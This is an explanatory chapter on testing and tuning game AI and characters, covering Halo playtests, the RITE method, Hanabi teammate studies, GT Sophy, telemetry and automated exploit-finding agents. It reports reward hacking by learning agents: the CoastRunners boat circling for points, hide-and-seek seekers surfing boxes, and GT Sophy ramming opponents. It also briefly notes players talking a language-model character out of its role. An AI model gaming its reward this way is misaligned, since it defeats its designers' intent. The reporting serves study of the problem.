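The difference in "very intelligent" answers is probably real. The slides don't give group sizes, but the percentages for the weak enemies all match whole numbers of people out of 25. If the other group had about 28 people, which fits its figures reasonably well, chance alone would produce a gap this wide only about once in 200 times.

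The cause is much less clear. The comparison appears under the heading "Lifespan", so the tough enemies probably survived longer, but the slides don't say whether anything else differed. Butcher (2001) explained in the forum post *don't stop to breathe* that enemies also used most of their attacks and manoeuvres more often at higher difficulty levels. If Bungie made the enemies tough by raising the difficulty, the second group also saw them attack and manoeuvre more often.

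Even if the enemies only became harder to kill, there are at least two possible reasons they seemed more intelligent. Players may assume that an enemy that is hard to beat is clever, or they may see more of what it can do. An enemy that survives for 20 seconds has time to take cover and throw a grenade, but one that dies in two seconds doesn't, however good its program is. A developer could test the second explanation by cutting clips of equal length from both versions and asking viewers to rate how intelligent the enemies seem.

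Players' mood may also have affected their ratings. Far more people found the difficulty "about right" with tough enemies, and people who are enjoying a fight may rate everything about it higher. The comparison also had only two levels of toughness, so it can't show at what point tougher enemies stop seeming smarter and start seeming unfair. A studio comparing how intelligent two AI programs look should match them for difficulty first. Otherwise the worse program could get the higher rating because its enemies have more health.

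### Players miss most of what a character does

In *Halo*, small aliens called Grunts run away when their leader, an Elite, dies. At first nobody in the playtests noticed, so Bungie kept making the reaction more obvious. In the finished game, every Grunt fled every time, screaming and waving his hands above his head, and half the time one of them shouted "Leader Dead, Run Away!" The designers, who had watched a lot of players, still estimated that less than a third made the connection, though this was a guess and not a survey result.

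Damian Isla, who worked on the AI of the next two *Halo* games, gave a likely reason. According to Game Developer, he thought that players couldn't keep track of small details in a frantic firefight. A player watching for the next enemy that might shoot may miss the Grunts' reaction to the Elite's death, which a designer would know to look for.

Players also mistake deliberate features for faults. In early versions of *Halo*, enemies paused briefly between seeing the player and recognising them as an enemy. Bungie had added the pause so that players could attack first, or retreat if they were in trouble. Playtesters thought it was a bug and said it made the AI look dumb, so Bungie removed it from every character.

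The pause later came back for one type of enemy, the Jackal snipers in *Halo 3*. In a fan-site post, *Teaming Up with Halo's AI*, Wu (2007) wrote that it turned one of the most frustrating parts of *Halo 2* into something far more enjoyable. This is one fan's opinion, but it is plausible, because a sniper is usually too far away for a pause to look foolish, and a player about to be shot from a distance badly needs the extra moment. The original playtests showed only that the pause looked bad on the enemies people met in those sessions.

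Bungie concluded from this that players should be able to see why an enemy does something. The developers abandoned hidden states (moods or plans that affect an enemy's behaviour without showing in its posture or speech) because unexplained decisions look random. They also used playtests to find the distance at which the AI looked best. Enemies seemed oblivious to danger when players sniped at them from far away, and robotic in very close combat. Bungie adjusted weapon ranges and the distance at which enemies became active to keep most fights between those extremes. So the players' good opinion of the AI depended partly on levels and weapons that hid its weaknesses, and the same enemies might look much worse in a level designed for a different AI.

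### Fixing a fault before the next player arrives

If designers understand a problem after watching three players fail in the same place, watching another 27 do so is mostly a waste, although 30 failures are very persuasive. *Using the RITE method to improve products* (Medlock, Wixon and colleagues, 2002) describes a faster procedure used at Microsoft, called Rapid Iterative Testing and Evaluation (RITE). The team fixes a fault as soon as it understands it, and the next players test the fix.

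After each player's session, the team meets to sort the problems it saw. If a problem has an obvious cause and a quick solution, someone fixes it before the next player starts. If the solution is obvious but slow, the team starts on the fix and adds it when it is ready. If the cause is unclear, or the test itself may have caused the problem, the team changes nothing and keeps watching. This works only if people with the authority to change the game attend the sessions and programmers have set aside time to make the changes.

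Medlock and colleagues used the method on the tutorial of *Age of Empires II*, a strategy game in which players gather resources and build armies. They tested it on 16 people who had never played that kind of game, revising it six times as they went. The tutorial confused the first player for a long time by giving an instruction to chop wood when there were no trees on the screen. The team put some trees in view and taught players how to look for more, and none of the other 15 had the problem.

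Another fault took two attempts to fix. The game sometimes told players to "train" soldiers and sometimes to "create" them, and six of the first eight players failed to produce any. Many thought they had to turn their villagers into swordsmen. The team blamed the inconsistency and wrote "train" everywhere, but the ninth player failed in the same way. The team then changed the word to "create", and the remaining seven players had no trouble. A conventional playtest would probably have ended with a report recommending consistent wording, and nobody would have discovered that this didn't solve the problem.

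In total, the team fixed 30 of the 31 problems it found. It made 36 fixes, and six of these, or 17%, repaired earlier fixes that had failed. (Medlock and colleagues give 20%, which is six divided by 30.)

Six people played the final version, and none of them ran into a problem that the team had already fixed. To work out how reassuring this is, suppose that a fault still affects a share p of all players. The chance that at least one of n players runs into it is

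1 − (1 − p)^n

A test with six players has an 88% chance of catching a fault that affects 30% of people, but only a 47% chance of catching one that affects 10%. These figures are the chance of catching a single remaining fault, although Medlock and colleagues present them as the chance that all the fixes worked. If three independent faults each still affected 10% of players, a six-player test would miss at least one of them about nine times in ten. It takes 29 players to have a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects 10% of people.

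RITE suits a tutorial because everyone in the room can see whether a player has managed to chop wood. It should work equally well for a guard who gets stuck in a doorway. It is less useful if players find the guard boring, since that could have many causes and the team can't fix it quickly. The team also can't average the players' opinions, because the game keeps changing and the first and last players have tried different versions. Medlock and colleagues warn that if a team makes several changes at once and the game gets worse, it may not know which change to undo.

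### Asking people whether they enjoyed it

Developers usually have to ask people how much they enjoy each version of a game to compare two versions. Many researchers have used the Game Experience Questionnaire, which gives separate scores for seven things, including competence, challenge, tension, and positive and negative feelings. It became popular without appearing in a formal peer-reviewed publication. Law, Brühlmann and Mekler (2018), in *Systematic Review and Validation of the Game Experience Questionnaire*, examined 73 publications that used it or its variants and found that misleading citations were common. They also tested the questionnaire on 633 people and found no evidence that it measures seven separate things.

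Each score combines the answers to several questions. Someone who feels tense should tend to agree with all the questions about tension, and those answers should differ at least somewhat from the answers about negative feelings. If the answers don't group this way, a developer who sees "tension" rise after a change to the guards can't be sure that the players were more tense, because they may have disliked something else. The answers can still be useful, but the labels on the scores are unreliable.

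*Development and validation of the player experience inventory* (Vanden Abeele, Spiel and colleagues, 2020) presents the PXI, a questionnaire developed with the help of 64 experts on players' experience and tested in five studies with 529 people. It measures both the immediate effects of design choices, such as whether the controls are easy to use, and the emotional effects, such as whether players feel immersed or feel that they have mastered the game. Having both helps developers decide what to change. If players report little sense of mastery and also found the controls difficult, the problem may be the controls rather than the characters.

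Perrig, Scharowski and colleagues (2024) tested the PXI with 1,518 players in *Independent validation of the Player Experience Inventory*. The immersion questions caused difficulties, but the results were mostly favourable, so the PXI is a safer choice than the older questionnaire. Its questions cover the experience of playing as a whole, however, so it can't isolate the effect of one character. To learn whether the guard's new eyesight makes the game more enjoyable, the developer has to give one group of players the old guard and another group the new one, and keep everything else the same.

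### Whether humanlike characters are more fun

Much of the work on humanlike bots assumes that players will enjoy them more. Soni and Hingston (2008) tested this in *Bots Trained to Play Like a Human are More Fun*. They trained neural networks to play a shooting game like a human, then had gamers play against these bots and against one with hand-written rules. The players clearly preferred the trained bots. However, the trained bots may have differed in other ways, such as being less predictable or easier to beat. With only one hand-written opponent, it is hard to tell whether players liked the humanness or just disliked that particular bot.

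Players may want different things from a companion. Friedman (2019), in *Desirable Behaviors for Companion Bots in First-Person Shooters*, gave people two computer-controlled teammates. One, Ethan, was a simplified version of the BotPrize winner UT^2, without the features that made UT^2 seem human. Players preferred Ethan to the other bot by 17 to 13, a margin that could easily arise by chance. They cared whether a companion was helpful and scored well. The study is too small to show that humanness doesn't matter in a teammate, but there was no sign that players missed it.

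The best evidence on teammates comes from *Hanabi*, a cooperative card game. Players try to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5, for a perfect score of 25. Each player sees their partner's cards but not their own, and can communicate only through a limited number of hints about colours or numbers. The game is a demanding test of cooperation because a good partner has to work out why you gave a particular hint.

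Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, asked 29 people to play three games with each of two AI partners, without telling them which was which. SmartBot followed hand-written rules, while Other-Play had been trained by reinforcement learning to cooperate with partners it had never met. The researchers expected people to score higher with Other-Play and to prefer it.

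The scores with the two partners didn't differ significantly, but the players clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better and thought it was the better player. With only 29 players, the study may have missed a real difference in the partners' effectiveness, so individual cases are more informative. Three players scored 24 with Other-Play, and all three gave the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. Two of them had scored twice as many points in total with Other-Play as with SmartBot.

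Their comments suggest this was because Other-Play often failed to act on hints. One player complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away." AI partners that learn by playing with each other can develop private conventions, such as using a colour hint to tell the partner to discard a certain card. Other-Play's training was supposed to prevent this but didn't always succeed. A human who doesn't know the convention will think the partner is irrational, even when the team is doing well.

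The 19 experienced players rated Other-Play much worse than the 10 novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Experts have firm expectations about what a sensible partner does, so they notice when a partner fails to meet them. A playtest with only newcomers, like Bungie's, could therefore have missed much of the problem.

In a larger experiment, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) had 241 people each play with two of eight types of partner (*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*). Some of the best-rated partners had learned by a newer method, off-belief learning, whose simplest version relies only on information from the game and not on conventions. The 2021 result therefore doesn't show that people dislike learned partners in general. SmartBot and Other-Play also got similar ratings this time, which is hard to reconcile with the clear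 preference for SmartBot in 2021. The difference may be partly because the 2021 group contained many experienced players, who were Other-Play's harshest critics.

The larger experiment confirmed that preference and performance are only loosely related. Among partners that did not play at random, the correlation between a team's score and the player's rating of the partner was 0.20, so the score accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings. Siu and colleagues also looked for measures that a computer could calculate without human players. None predicted ratings strongly either, partly because people differ in how generously they rate. Even a measure that ranked the partners perfectly would correlate only moderately with individual ratings.

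Obvious blunders seem to be especially damaging. Siu and colleagues gave players a button to press whenever a partner's move seemed questionable. Of the presses that came after the partner played a card, 43% followed a card the partner already knew was useless. The researchers also estimate that if a partner threw away a card it knew was playable 1 percentage point more often, its rating would fall by nine points on a 35-point scale. That estimate shouldn't be taken literally, because a full percentage point is far outside the data. In games between AI partners, every partner except the random one made this mistake at most about 0.5% of the time. The partners also differed in many other ways that could have affected their ratings.

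The button would be useful in ordinary playtests because it records when a character loses the player's confidence, which players may have forgotten by the time they fill in the survey. It would also help to include a human partner for comparison. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), 94 people each played two rounds of *Hanabi* with a person, two with a rule-based partner and two with a learned one, as part of developing new questionnaires on cooperation. Without the human rounds, a developer can tell which AI partner people prefer, but not whether a low rating comes from the AI or from frustration with the game itself.

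### Making a champion driver worth racing

Sony first built its racing agent GT Sophy to beat the best human players of *Gran Turismo*, and then had to turn it into an opponent for everyone else. It learned by reinforcement, with rewards for progress around the track and penalties for things like collisions. According to Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026), internal tests a week before its first public match in July 2021 showed that it was crashing into opponents on purpose. Testers at Polyphony Digital, the studio that makes the game, said it would be disqualified for driving like that. The team changed the rewards and trained new agents within the week. GT Sophy's team lost to four top players that month by 86 points to 70, then won the rematch in October by 104 to 52.

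Fair driving was hard to specify because racing has no exact rule for it. Human stewards watch replays and decide who was at fault, taking the circumstances into account. The developers similarly had to rely on experts. In an interview for GTPlanet's *How Sophy 2.0 is Different, and What Comes Next* (2023), Sony AI's Kaushik Subramanian said that Polyphony's experts drove against a new version and reported anything unacceptable. The researchers then looked for the reward most likely to have caused it, removed or adjusted that reward, retrained the agent and sent it back.

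An agent that can beat champions is no fun for most people to race, so Sony also had to make it easier to race against. For GT Sophy's first public release in 2023, the developers playtested many possible formats. Sony AI's *From Research to Deployment in One Year* explains that they settled on races in which the human had a faster car than GT Sophy, except in a one-on-one mode with equal cars. The developers deliberately kept version 2.0, released later that year, from being superhuman. They wanted it to feel like racing another person, so it sometimes lost control in a corner or turned too late and left the track. One technique they tried was to ignore the agent's steering and pedal commands at random moments, so that it had to recover.

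This process resembles RITE, but it is much slower. Medlock and colleagues wanted fixes ready in less than two hours, and a faulty rule in a conventional opponent may take minutes to correct, but Subramanian said that training GT Sophy for a single car took about ten days. Sony AI describes a method that may shorten this delay by adjusting the finished agent's behaviour, for example to make it drive more cautiously. The method can work with as few as 100 laps of extra data, compared with 80,000 for an earlier approach. If it works for the faults testers complain about, developers could change a learned opponent between playtests without retraining it.

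Recent versions let players do more of the tuning. Sony AI (2025) announced that version 2.1 would let them choose GT Sophy's car, the track and how quickly its tyres wear out, so they can match the difficulty to their skill. Version 3.0 followed in December 2025 as part of a paid expansion. Sony AI says players have strongly supported the work but gives no survey figures, so its account is better evidence of how a studio tunes an opponent than of how much people enjoy the result. The account also doesn't show whether the deliberate mistakes helped, because the cars, tracks and driving style also changed between versions.

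Some studios now test characters with the public before a full release. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes Ella, an AI teammate in the shooter *PUBG* that players can talk to during a match. The publisher, Krafton, tested Ella publicly on PC from 17 June to 1 July 2026. Two weeks of play at home can reveal problems that an hour in a laboratory would miss, but the players who join probably already like the idea of an AI teammate.

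## Reading player telemetry

Developers were already using telemetry in the 1990s. *Half-Life*'s developers made the game log each player's position, health, weapons and time, along with major actions such as saving, according to a 1999 account quoted in Intelligent Artifice's *Gameplay metrics* (2015). They used the records to fine-tune the game once most of it was playable.

Studios now collect far more data. According to GameSpot's *The Science of Playtesting*, 1.3 million people played 20 million matches in the public test of *Gears of War 3*, and its maker, Epic Games, tracked all 23 billion bullets they fired. In 2012, 343 Industries, the studio that took over *Halo* from Bungie, began rebuilding its telemetry so that data would arrive during a match and not only at the end. Collecting data has become easier than choosing what to look at, which GDC Vault's *Making "Big Data" Work for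 'Halo'*, a summary of the studio's talk, calls a daunting challenge.

### From a question to a log

A team does best to start with a question, such as whether players die where the designers intended. It then defines the events to record, which takes more care than it seems to. For example, if a companion revives a player who has been shot, the team has to decide whether that counts as a death.

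The log should also record each event's place, time and build (the version of the game), and which characters were nearby. Without the build, deaths from before and after a fix get mixed together, and without the companion's position, nobody can work out later whether he was in the way. Drachen, Canossa and Sørensen (2013), in *Gameplay Metrics in Game User Research*, therefore advise designers and researchers to agree early on what to track, and to keep the logging system flexible because they will think of new questions.

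Some questions also need a baseline to compare players' data with. The lead level designer of the shooting game *Kane & Lynch: Dog Days* wanted to know whether players followed the intended route. The researchers asked the level designers to play the levels as intended, drew the designers' path on the map as a strip two metres wide, and marked every place where a tester left it.

The team can then add up the events and look for anything odd, but it usually has to go back to individual sessions to explain what it finds. Microsoft's *The high-tech research behind making Halo 5* reports that players in the game's public test seemed to be winning a rare medal every few minutes. The medal was for catching a weapon that the player had blown into the air with a grenade. Windows Central's *Microsoft Research joins 343 Industries on the hunt for Halo 5's bugs* describes how the team, having seen the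 totals, used the game's spectator mode to watch the play itself. The totals had shown that something was wrong, but not that the cause was a glitch.

### Joining logs to video and questions

Microsoft's game researchers designed a system called Tracking Real-Time User Experience (TRUE) around this return to the individual player, and described it in a 2008 article. *A Brief Overview of Data Mining and Analytics in Games* (Wallner, 2019) counts that article among the first research articles on the subject. TRUE linked the event log to video and to short survey questions that players answered during the game. If deaths rose sharply in one fight, a researcher could look up what had killed the players, check whether they had found the fight too hard, and then watch the deaths on video.

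IO Interactive, the studio behind *Kane & Lynch*, used a similar combination to look for frustration. In one part of the game, its researchers saw several testers groan or throw the controller away. For one of these players, they compared a second-by-second log with video of him and his screen. He had kept dying in the same place. With each attempt he ran faster along the same route, killed fewer enemies, and looked around less, and he hardly used weapons or objects lying around.

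The researchers then searched the logs of 22 randomly chosen testers and found the same pattern in six. They turned it into a rule that flagged a stretch of play as frustrated if all of these things happened together:

- the player died at least twice in roughly the same place
- the player moved faster than his or her average for the session
- the number of enemies killed fell with each attempt
- so did the number of weapons and ammunition packs picked up.

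Finally, they showed the six players replays of their sessions, and all six confirmed that they had been frustrated in the stretches the rule had flagged.

This is encouraging, but the researchers had used the same six people to set the rule's values, so it still needed testing on new players. They also didn't interview the other 16, some of whom may have been just as frustrated but shown it differently, perhaps by standing still or wandering off. Drachen and colleagues acknowledge that people may react in other ways and that the rule may not work in other games. The rule is attractive because a computer can apply it to every session, while a researcher watching 25 testers at once will miss most of these moments.

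### Heat maps

A heat map is a map of a level, coloured by how often something happened in each spot. Bungie gave *Halo 3* players heat maps of their own matches, on which a darker red meant more deaths or kills. GamesRadar's *How Bungie designed your favourite multiplayer maps* reports that heat maps also helped the studio adjust the layout of its levels.

A red patch can be a place that many players pass through, so deaths per visit are usually more informative than deaths. The colour also doesn't show what killed the players. After the release of *Tomb Raider: Underworld*, its developers divided one complicated area into squares about five metres across and made a separate map for each of eight causes of death. In one of the deadliest squares, an enemy called a Thrall attacked players near a difficult jump. Either removing the Thrall or making the jump easier might have solved the problem.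 In another spot, both tarantulas and traps killed players, but the tarantulas killed too few to explain the total. A designer who had seen only the red patch might have weakened the tarantulas and left the traps alone.

Players sometimes die because of the environment rather than another character. In one test session of *Fragile Alliance 2*, a team game about robberies, the environment killed a large share of the robbers. A map of the deaths showed that most of these players had been run over by trains on a railway line. The developers added a signal to warn of approaching trains. Drachen and colleagues say this solved the problem, but they give no figures from before and after the change.

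A map of about 38,000 deaths on one level of the same game showed that the computer-controlled police had killed players all over it. Drachen and colleagues concluded that the officers' "search & destroy behavior" was working excellently. The map is good evidence that the officers could reach every part of the level, but it doesn't show whether they seemed clever. The players were also the game's designers, who knew where to hide.

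Francois Boucher-Genesse, a designer at Bungie, told Boutros (2008), in *GDMag Q&A*, that the places where most testers died were sometimes the ones they rated as the most fun. His example was the fight against the Scarab, a huge walking machine in *Halo 3*, where people died so often that he could hardly believe the ratings. A team that had only the heat map of deaths would probably have made the Scarab weaker.

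### What to log about characters

Data on deaths is most useful for studying enemies. For shopkeepers, companions and passers-by, the useful events are players' choices about how to interact with them, and most of these choices have more than one explanation.

| What the log shows | What it may mean | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Players speak to a character again without needing to | They enjoy his company | They forgot where he told them to go |
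| Players skip his lines | He is dull | They heard the lines before they last died |
| Players stay close to a companion | They rely on her | The path is narrow |
| Players take the long way round a guard | They find him threatening | There is treasure on the other route |
| Players kill a harmless character | He annoys them | He carries money |

Counts of player actions should be read alongside the number of players who had the opportunity to act. Suppose 10,000 players meet a ferryman and 500 kill him, while 200 meet a priest and 50 kill him. Players who meet the priest are five times as likely to kill him (25% versus 5%), but the kill counts alone would make the ferryman seem more hated.

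Studios can log the characters as well as the players. *The 6th Wave* (2023), a white paper on game data, says that companies do this to monitor how their AI bots behave and perform. For the stealth guard, useful entries would include whether he was patrolling or chasing and whether he could see the player. A developer could then distinguish a guard who never noticed the intruder from one who noticed but got stuck behind a crate, two failures that look the same on a heat map.

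### A companion in a doorway

In this invented example, players of an adventure game keep dying in a hospital corridor while a companion is with them. The log contains 480 deaths there, and the companion was within two metres of the player in 360 of them, or 75%. That proves little by itself, because a companion is supposed to stay close, so the team has to compare it with the share of time he was that close. Players spent 100 hours in the corridor, 50 of them with the companion within two metres. They therefore died 7.2 times an hour when he was close and 2.4 times an hour when he wasn't.

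The companion could still be harmless. If his program sends him to the player's side whenever a fight turns dangerous, he will be present at many deaths he didn't cause. The team therefore watches video of 20 randomly chosen deaths that happened with him nearby, and of 20 fights in which he was nearby and the player survived. In 14 of the deaths, the player backs towards a doorway and can't get through because the companion is standing in it. This happens in only two of the fights that players survived.

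The programmers make him step aside when a player backs into him. The team then randomly gives 2,000 new players the old build and 2,000 others the new one. In the old build, 440 players (22%) die in the corridor at least once, compared with 300 (15%) in the new build. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 4.6 to 9.4 percentage points, so the fix almost certainly helped. The team counts players instead of deaths because one person who dies 15 times would otherwise count as much as 15 people who each die once.

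Random assignment is important here. If the studio had instead given everyone the new build on Monday and compared that week with the week before, deaths might have fallen because the weakest players had quit or the rest had learned to avoid the corridor. The team should also check the other rooms, since a companion who steps aside may let enemies through.

Data from live players can reveal much smaller effects than a playtest can. The studio would need about 19,500 players for each build to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 15% to 14%. With a million players for each, a difference of 0.1 percentage points would be roughly at the edge of statistical significance, and the team would have to decide whether a difference that small matters.

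A difference in telemetry between two versions of a game sometimes reflects only what each version allowed or required players to do. *Investigating Trading Mechanisms as a Driver for User Experience in Racing Games* (2024) compared a version of a racing game that gave players a random car after each race with one that made them buy or trade for cars in a shop. The game logged shop visits, playing time and distance driven. But the shop was closed in the first version and compulsory in the second, so a difference in visits couldn't show which system players preferred. Players also filled in questionnaires, which could at least address that.

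### What the logs leave out

Wallner calls the objectivity of telemetry both a strength and a kind of limitation, because a record that doesn't depend on players' opinions gives no reliable information about why they acted as they did. For example, the long time the first tester spent searching for trees in the *Age of Empires II* tutorial could look in a log like time spent enjoying the scenery.

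In slides on its approach to playtesting, Valve (2009) rates having players think aloud as effective for "why" questions, but warns that talking distracts them from the game and that people "don't know why they do what they do". Valve has also tried measuring how well players' skin conducts electricity, which changes with arousal. John Hopson, who led user research at Bungie, told GameSpot that such measurements added little to watching people and asking whether they were having fun. Epic had an employee join the *Gears of War 3* test every day, because its test manager thought charts alone couldn't show which problems were serious.

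The explanations usually come from far fewer people than the logs do. Microsoft (2014) analysed the matches of more than three million *Halo* players for up to seven months after release and surveyed 70 people about their experience.

Players who quit are a bigger problem, because they are missing from all later data. GameSpot's *360 achievements unlock developer tips, DLC dates* reports completion rates from Microsoft's Xbox achievement data. About 93% of *Halo 3* players finished the first chapter on normal difficulty, and 72% finished the campaign. For *Battlefield: Bad Company*, 70% finished the first chapter, 58% the second, 51% the third and 39% the whole campaign. Averages from the end of that game therefore cover a minority of its players, probably the ones who liked it best.

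A character can seem to improve because players who dislike him quit. Suppose 1,000 people start a game. Of these, 600 like the companion and talk to him at 80% of the campfires, while 400 dislike him and talk to him at 20%. The average in the first chapter is 56%. If he then drives away 300 of the players who dislike him, the average in the second chapter rises to 71%, although every remaining player behaves as before. The designers may wrongly think that players are warming to him.

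The studio can correct for this by following the same players throughout. The 700 who stayed also talked to him at 71% of the campfires in the first chapter, so the apparent improvement disappears. Microsoft's *Halo* analysis likewise followed a fixed group of players who had started in release week. To learn why the others left, the studio still has to contact them.

### When retention becomes the target

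Retention is the share of players who are still playing after a set time, such as 30 days. Wallner explains that studios watch it closely because subscription games, and free games that sell small extras, earn money only while people keep playing. Retention is also a sensible rough guide to quality, since most people eventually stop playing a game they hate.

Retention becomes a less reliable measure once a team starts changing the game to raise it. Suppose a studio makes a companion character's affection fall every day that the player stays away, and day-30 retention rises from 30% to 36%. Some of the extra players may have grown fond of the companion. Others may log in for two minutes to avoid losing the affection they had built up, and wish they didn't have to. The log counts both as returning players. A survey inside the game on day 30 wouldn't settle the question either, because it would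 miss the 64% who had left.

There is little direct evidence that retention targets make people like games less. Wallner reports critics' fears that "design by numbers" will replace designers' creativity and make games more alike, and considers these fears reasonable if data becomes the only basis for decisions. Developers reply that they use data to inform designers, not to replace them. Neither side offers measurements of enjoyment. There is better evidence for the more general point that players' behaviour can be a poor guide to what they like. The deadly Scarab fight was popular, and *Hanabi* players' ratings of their AI partners were only loosely related to their scores.

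A studio could test the affection rule by turning it on for a random half of new players. After a month, the studio would ask people from both halves, including those who had quit, whether they were glad they had spent the time. If the rule brought more people back but fewer were glad, the studio would know it had raised retention by making the game worse.

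## Finding exploits before players do

Studios can spot an exploit like the stealth guard's crate in telemetry only once players are using it, so they also look for exploits before release. Human testers do much of this work by trying things most players wouldn't, and software increasingly helps them.

### Exploiting a character and exploiting a game

Players exploit a character by finding a situation it handles badly. For example, a crate can be a safe spot, where the player can attack a guard who can't reach him. An enemy who gets stuck behind a cart because of broken pathfinding is also an easy target. Other characters react so predictably that a player can trigger the reaction at will. Players can also sometimes talk a language-model character out of its role.

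In EA's ice hockey game *NHL 26*, players can use decoy movements called dekes to draw the goalie out of position. This is a normal part of hockey, but it becomes an exploit if the goalie falls for the same trick nearly every time. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues, 2026) reports that playtesters searched for such weaknesses in sessions lasting hours and found at least six. The paper doesn't identify the shots involved, because players could use them.

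A learning agent can also exploit the game itself. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game, by maximising its score. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but not for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared, so it never needed to finish the race. It kept catching fire and crashing into other boats, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players. AI agents can exploit other kinds of tests in a similar way.

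Three years later, OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents exploited a game's physics. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, rewarded a team of hiders for staying out of sight and a team of seekers for seeing them. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, the seekers learned to climb in using ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps in place far away. The researchers expected no further strategies, but after 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and "surf" it to the shelter. This worked because agents could move themselves even when they were off the ground, and a box they held moved with them. The hiders then learned to lock all the boxes before building.

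Developers would fix the goalie's weakness by changing the goalie. They would have to change the scoring or the agent's reward to stop the boat from circling, and the physics to stop the surfing.

### Why small tests miss rare faults

If a guard falls through the floor in one session out of 10,000, the chance that it happens at least once in 300 playtests is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^300 ≈ 3%

The studio will almost certainly miss it. If people then play a million sessions after launch, it will happen about 100 times.

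Playtests that find no failures still limit how common a fault can be. The upper limit is the failure rate, p, that would give only a 5% chance of seeing no failures in n sessions. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet had a particular complication, and said it holds for more than 30 cases.

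| Sessions with no failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in a million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

If each session lasts an hour, 30,000 sessions would take one full-time tester about 15 years.

The rule also assumes the sessions are independent and testers notice every failure. If 30 people play ten sessions each and always repeat their own habits, the studio learns little more than it would from 30 sessions, for which the limit is 10%. The rule further assumes that test sessions resemble the ones players will have, which is false for exploits because players copy tricks from each other.

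The rule can mislead badly when behaviour changes, as it can in hide-and-seek. The hiders had learned to lock the ramps away after about 130 million games, but the seekers needed more than 200 million further games to learn surfing. A tester who had seen no surfing at the 130-million mark could have calculated an extremely low upper limit on its frequency, but that limit would have been useless for predicting the seekers' later behaviour.

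### Bots that follow a script

Automated playtesting lets developers run far more sessions. The simplest version is a bot with hand-written rules. Walk Monster, a tool built during the development of the puzzle game *The Witness*, explored the map to find places where players could get stuck or reach areas they weren't meant to enter. According to *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2021), Walk Monster did this impressively well with fairly simple rules, partly because movement in the game is practically two-dimensional.

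*Towards Automated Video Game Testing* (2022) describes ICARUS, a bot that tries to complete adventure games like a speedrunner. It looks for crashes, freezes and soft locks, in which the game keeps running but the player can no longer progress. People have little work to do afterwards separating real faults from false alarms, since a crash is always a fault.

Testing that just presses buttons and moves sliders can cover tens of thousands of games, but it is unlikely to reveal that a guard can't climb. *A Unified Framework for Mini-game Testing* (2023) presents iExplorer, which finds these controls in screenshots and operates them according to their type. On the Chinese app WeChat, it tested 76,000 small games in 30 days and found 22,144 real bugs, about three for every ten games.

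Testers also have to write a separate script for each task, and game updates often break these scripts, according to *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025). Developers of a popular online game may make hundreds of code changes a day.

### Agents that look for new places

A learning agent can teach itself to get around. In *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues at Electronic Arts used such agents to find exploits and test how difficult maps were. The following year, Gordillo and colleagues built agents that were rewarded only for reaching places they had rarely or never visited.

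They tested 320 agents on a map 500 metres long and wide, with walls to climb, lifts, and gaps that took several jumps to cross. The agents received their own position and movement, and the distance to nearby objects in 12 directions. Some versions also received a picture of what was in front of them. A position counted as new if it was more than five metres from every position already on the list. The reward for reaching a position was

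R = 0.5 × (1 − N / 500)

where N is the number of visits to it so far. The reward fell to half its maximum after 250 visits and to nothing after 500. Each attempt lasted a minute of game time, and the next one usually started from a place that the agents had seldom visited, so an agent could continue from halfway up a climb.

The researchers didn't use a navigation mesh, the map of where computer-controlled characters can walk. Players can often reach places outside the mesh, and a tester restricted to it would miss the faults there.

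To measure coverage, the team estimated that the agents could reach about 25,000 separate points on the map. The agents with a camera picture reached about 90% of these in around 24 hours. Agents that moved at random used the same restarting rule but reached only the areas that were easy to get to.

Storing every route would have taken too much space. Designers drew boundaries around the playable area and around places that players shouldn't reach, and the system saved only routes that crossed a boundary somewhere new. The system also counted how many attempts ended in each place, because an unusually high count suggested that agents were getting stuck there.

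The agents escaped through a wall segment that the researchers had deliberately made passable. They also found faults that nobody had planted. They got stuck in a gap between two objects, and the physics threw them into the sky. At one corner, the slope of the walls let them climb onto a platform without using the lift. They found all the planted traps and one accidental one. These results are good evidence that the method works on a map like this, but they don't show what share of faults it would find in a commercial game, because the researchers designed the map for the experiment.

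A route that leaves the playable area is suspicious by definition, so some routes could be flagged using the boundaries alone. Designers still had to look at the routes in the game and decide what to do about them. The climb onto the platform, for example, looks like a fault only to someone who knows that the lift was supposed to be the only way up.

*Curiosity Driven Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for 3D Game Testing* (Ferdous, Kifetew and colleagues, 2025) found that several curiosity-driven agents working together covered more of a 3D game than one agent did, and in less time.

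Agents can cover most of the map without testing the characters. An agent rewarded for reaching new positions might climb onto the crate, but it would have no reason to stay there and throw bottles at the guard. Developers could also reward it for putting the guard into new states, but they would have to choose those states carefully. Baker and colleagues rewarded agents for novelty in the hide-and-seek world. When only the boxes' positions counted, the agents moved the boxes a lot. When other details, such as the boxes' rotation and speed, also counted, the agents moved them much less, probably because almost anything they did now counted as new.

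### Combining exploration with winning

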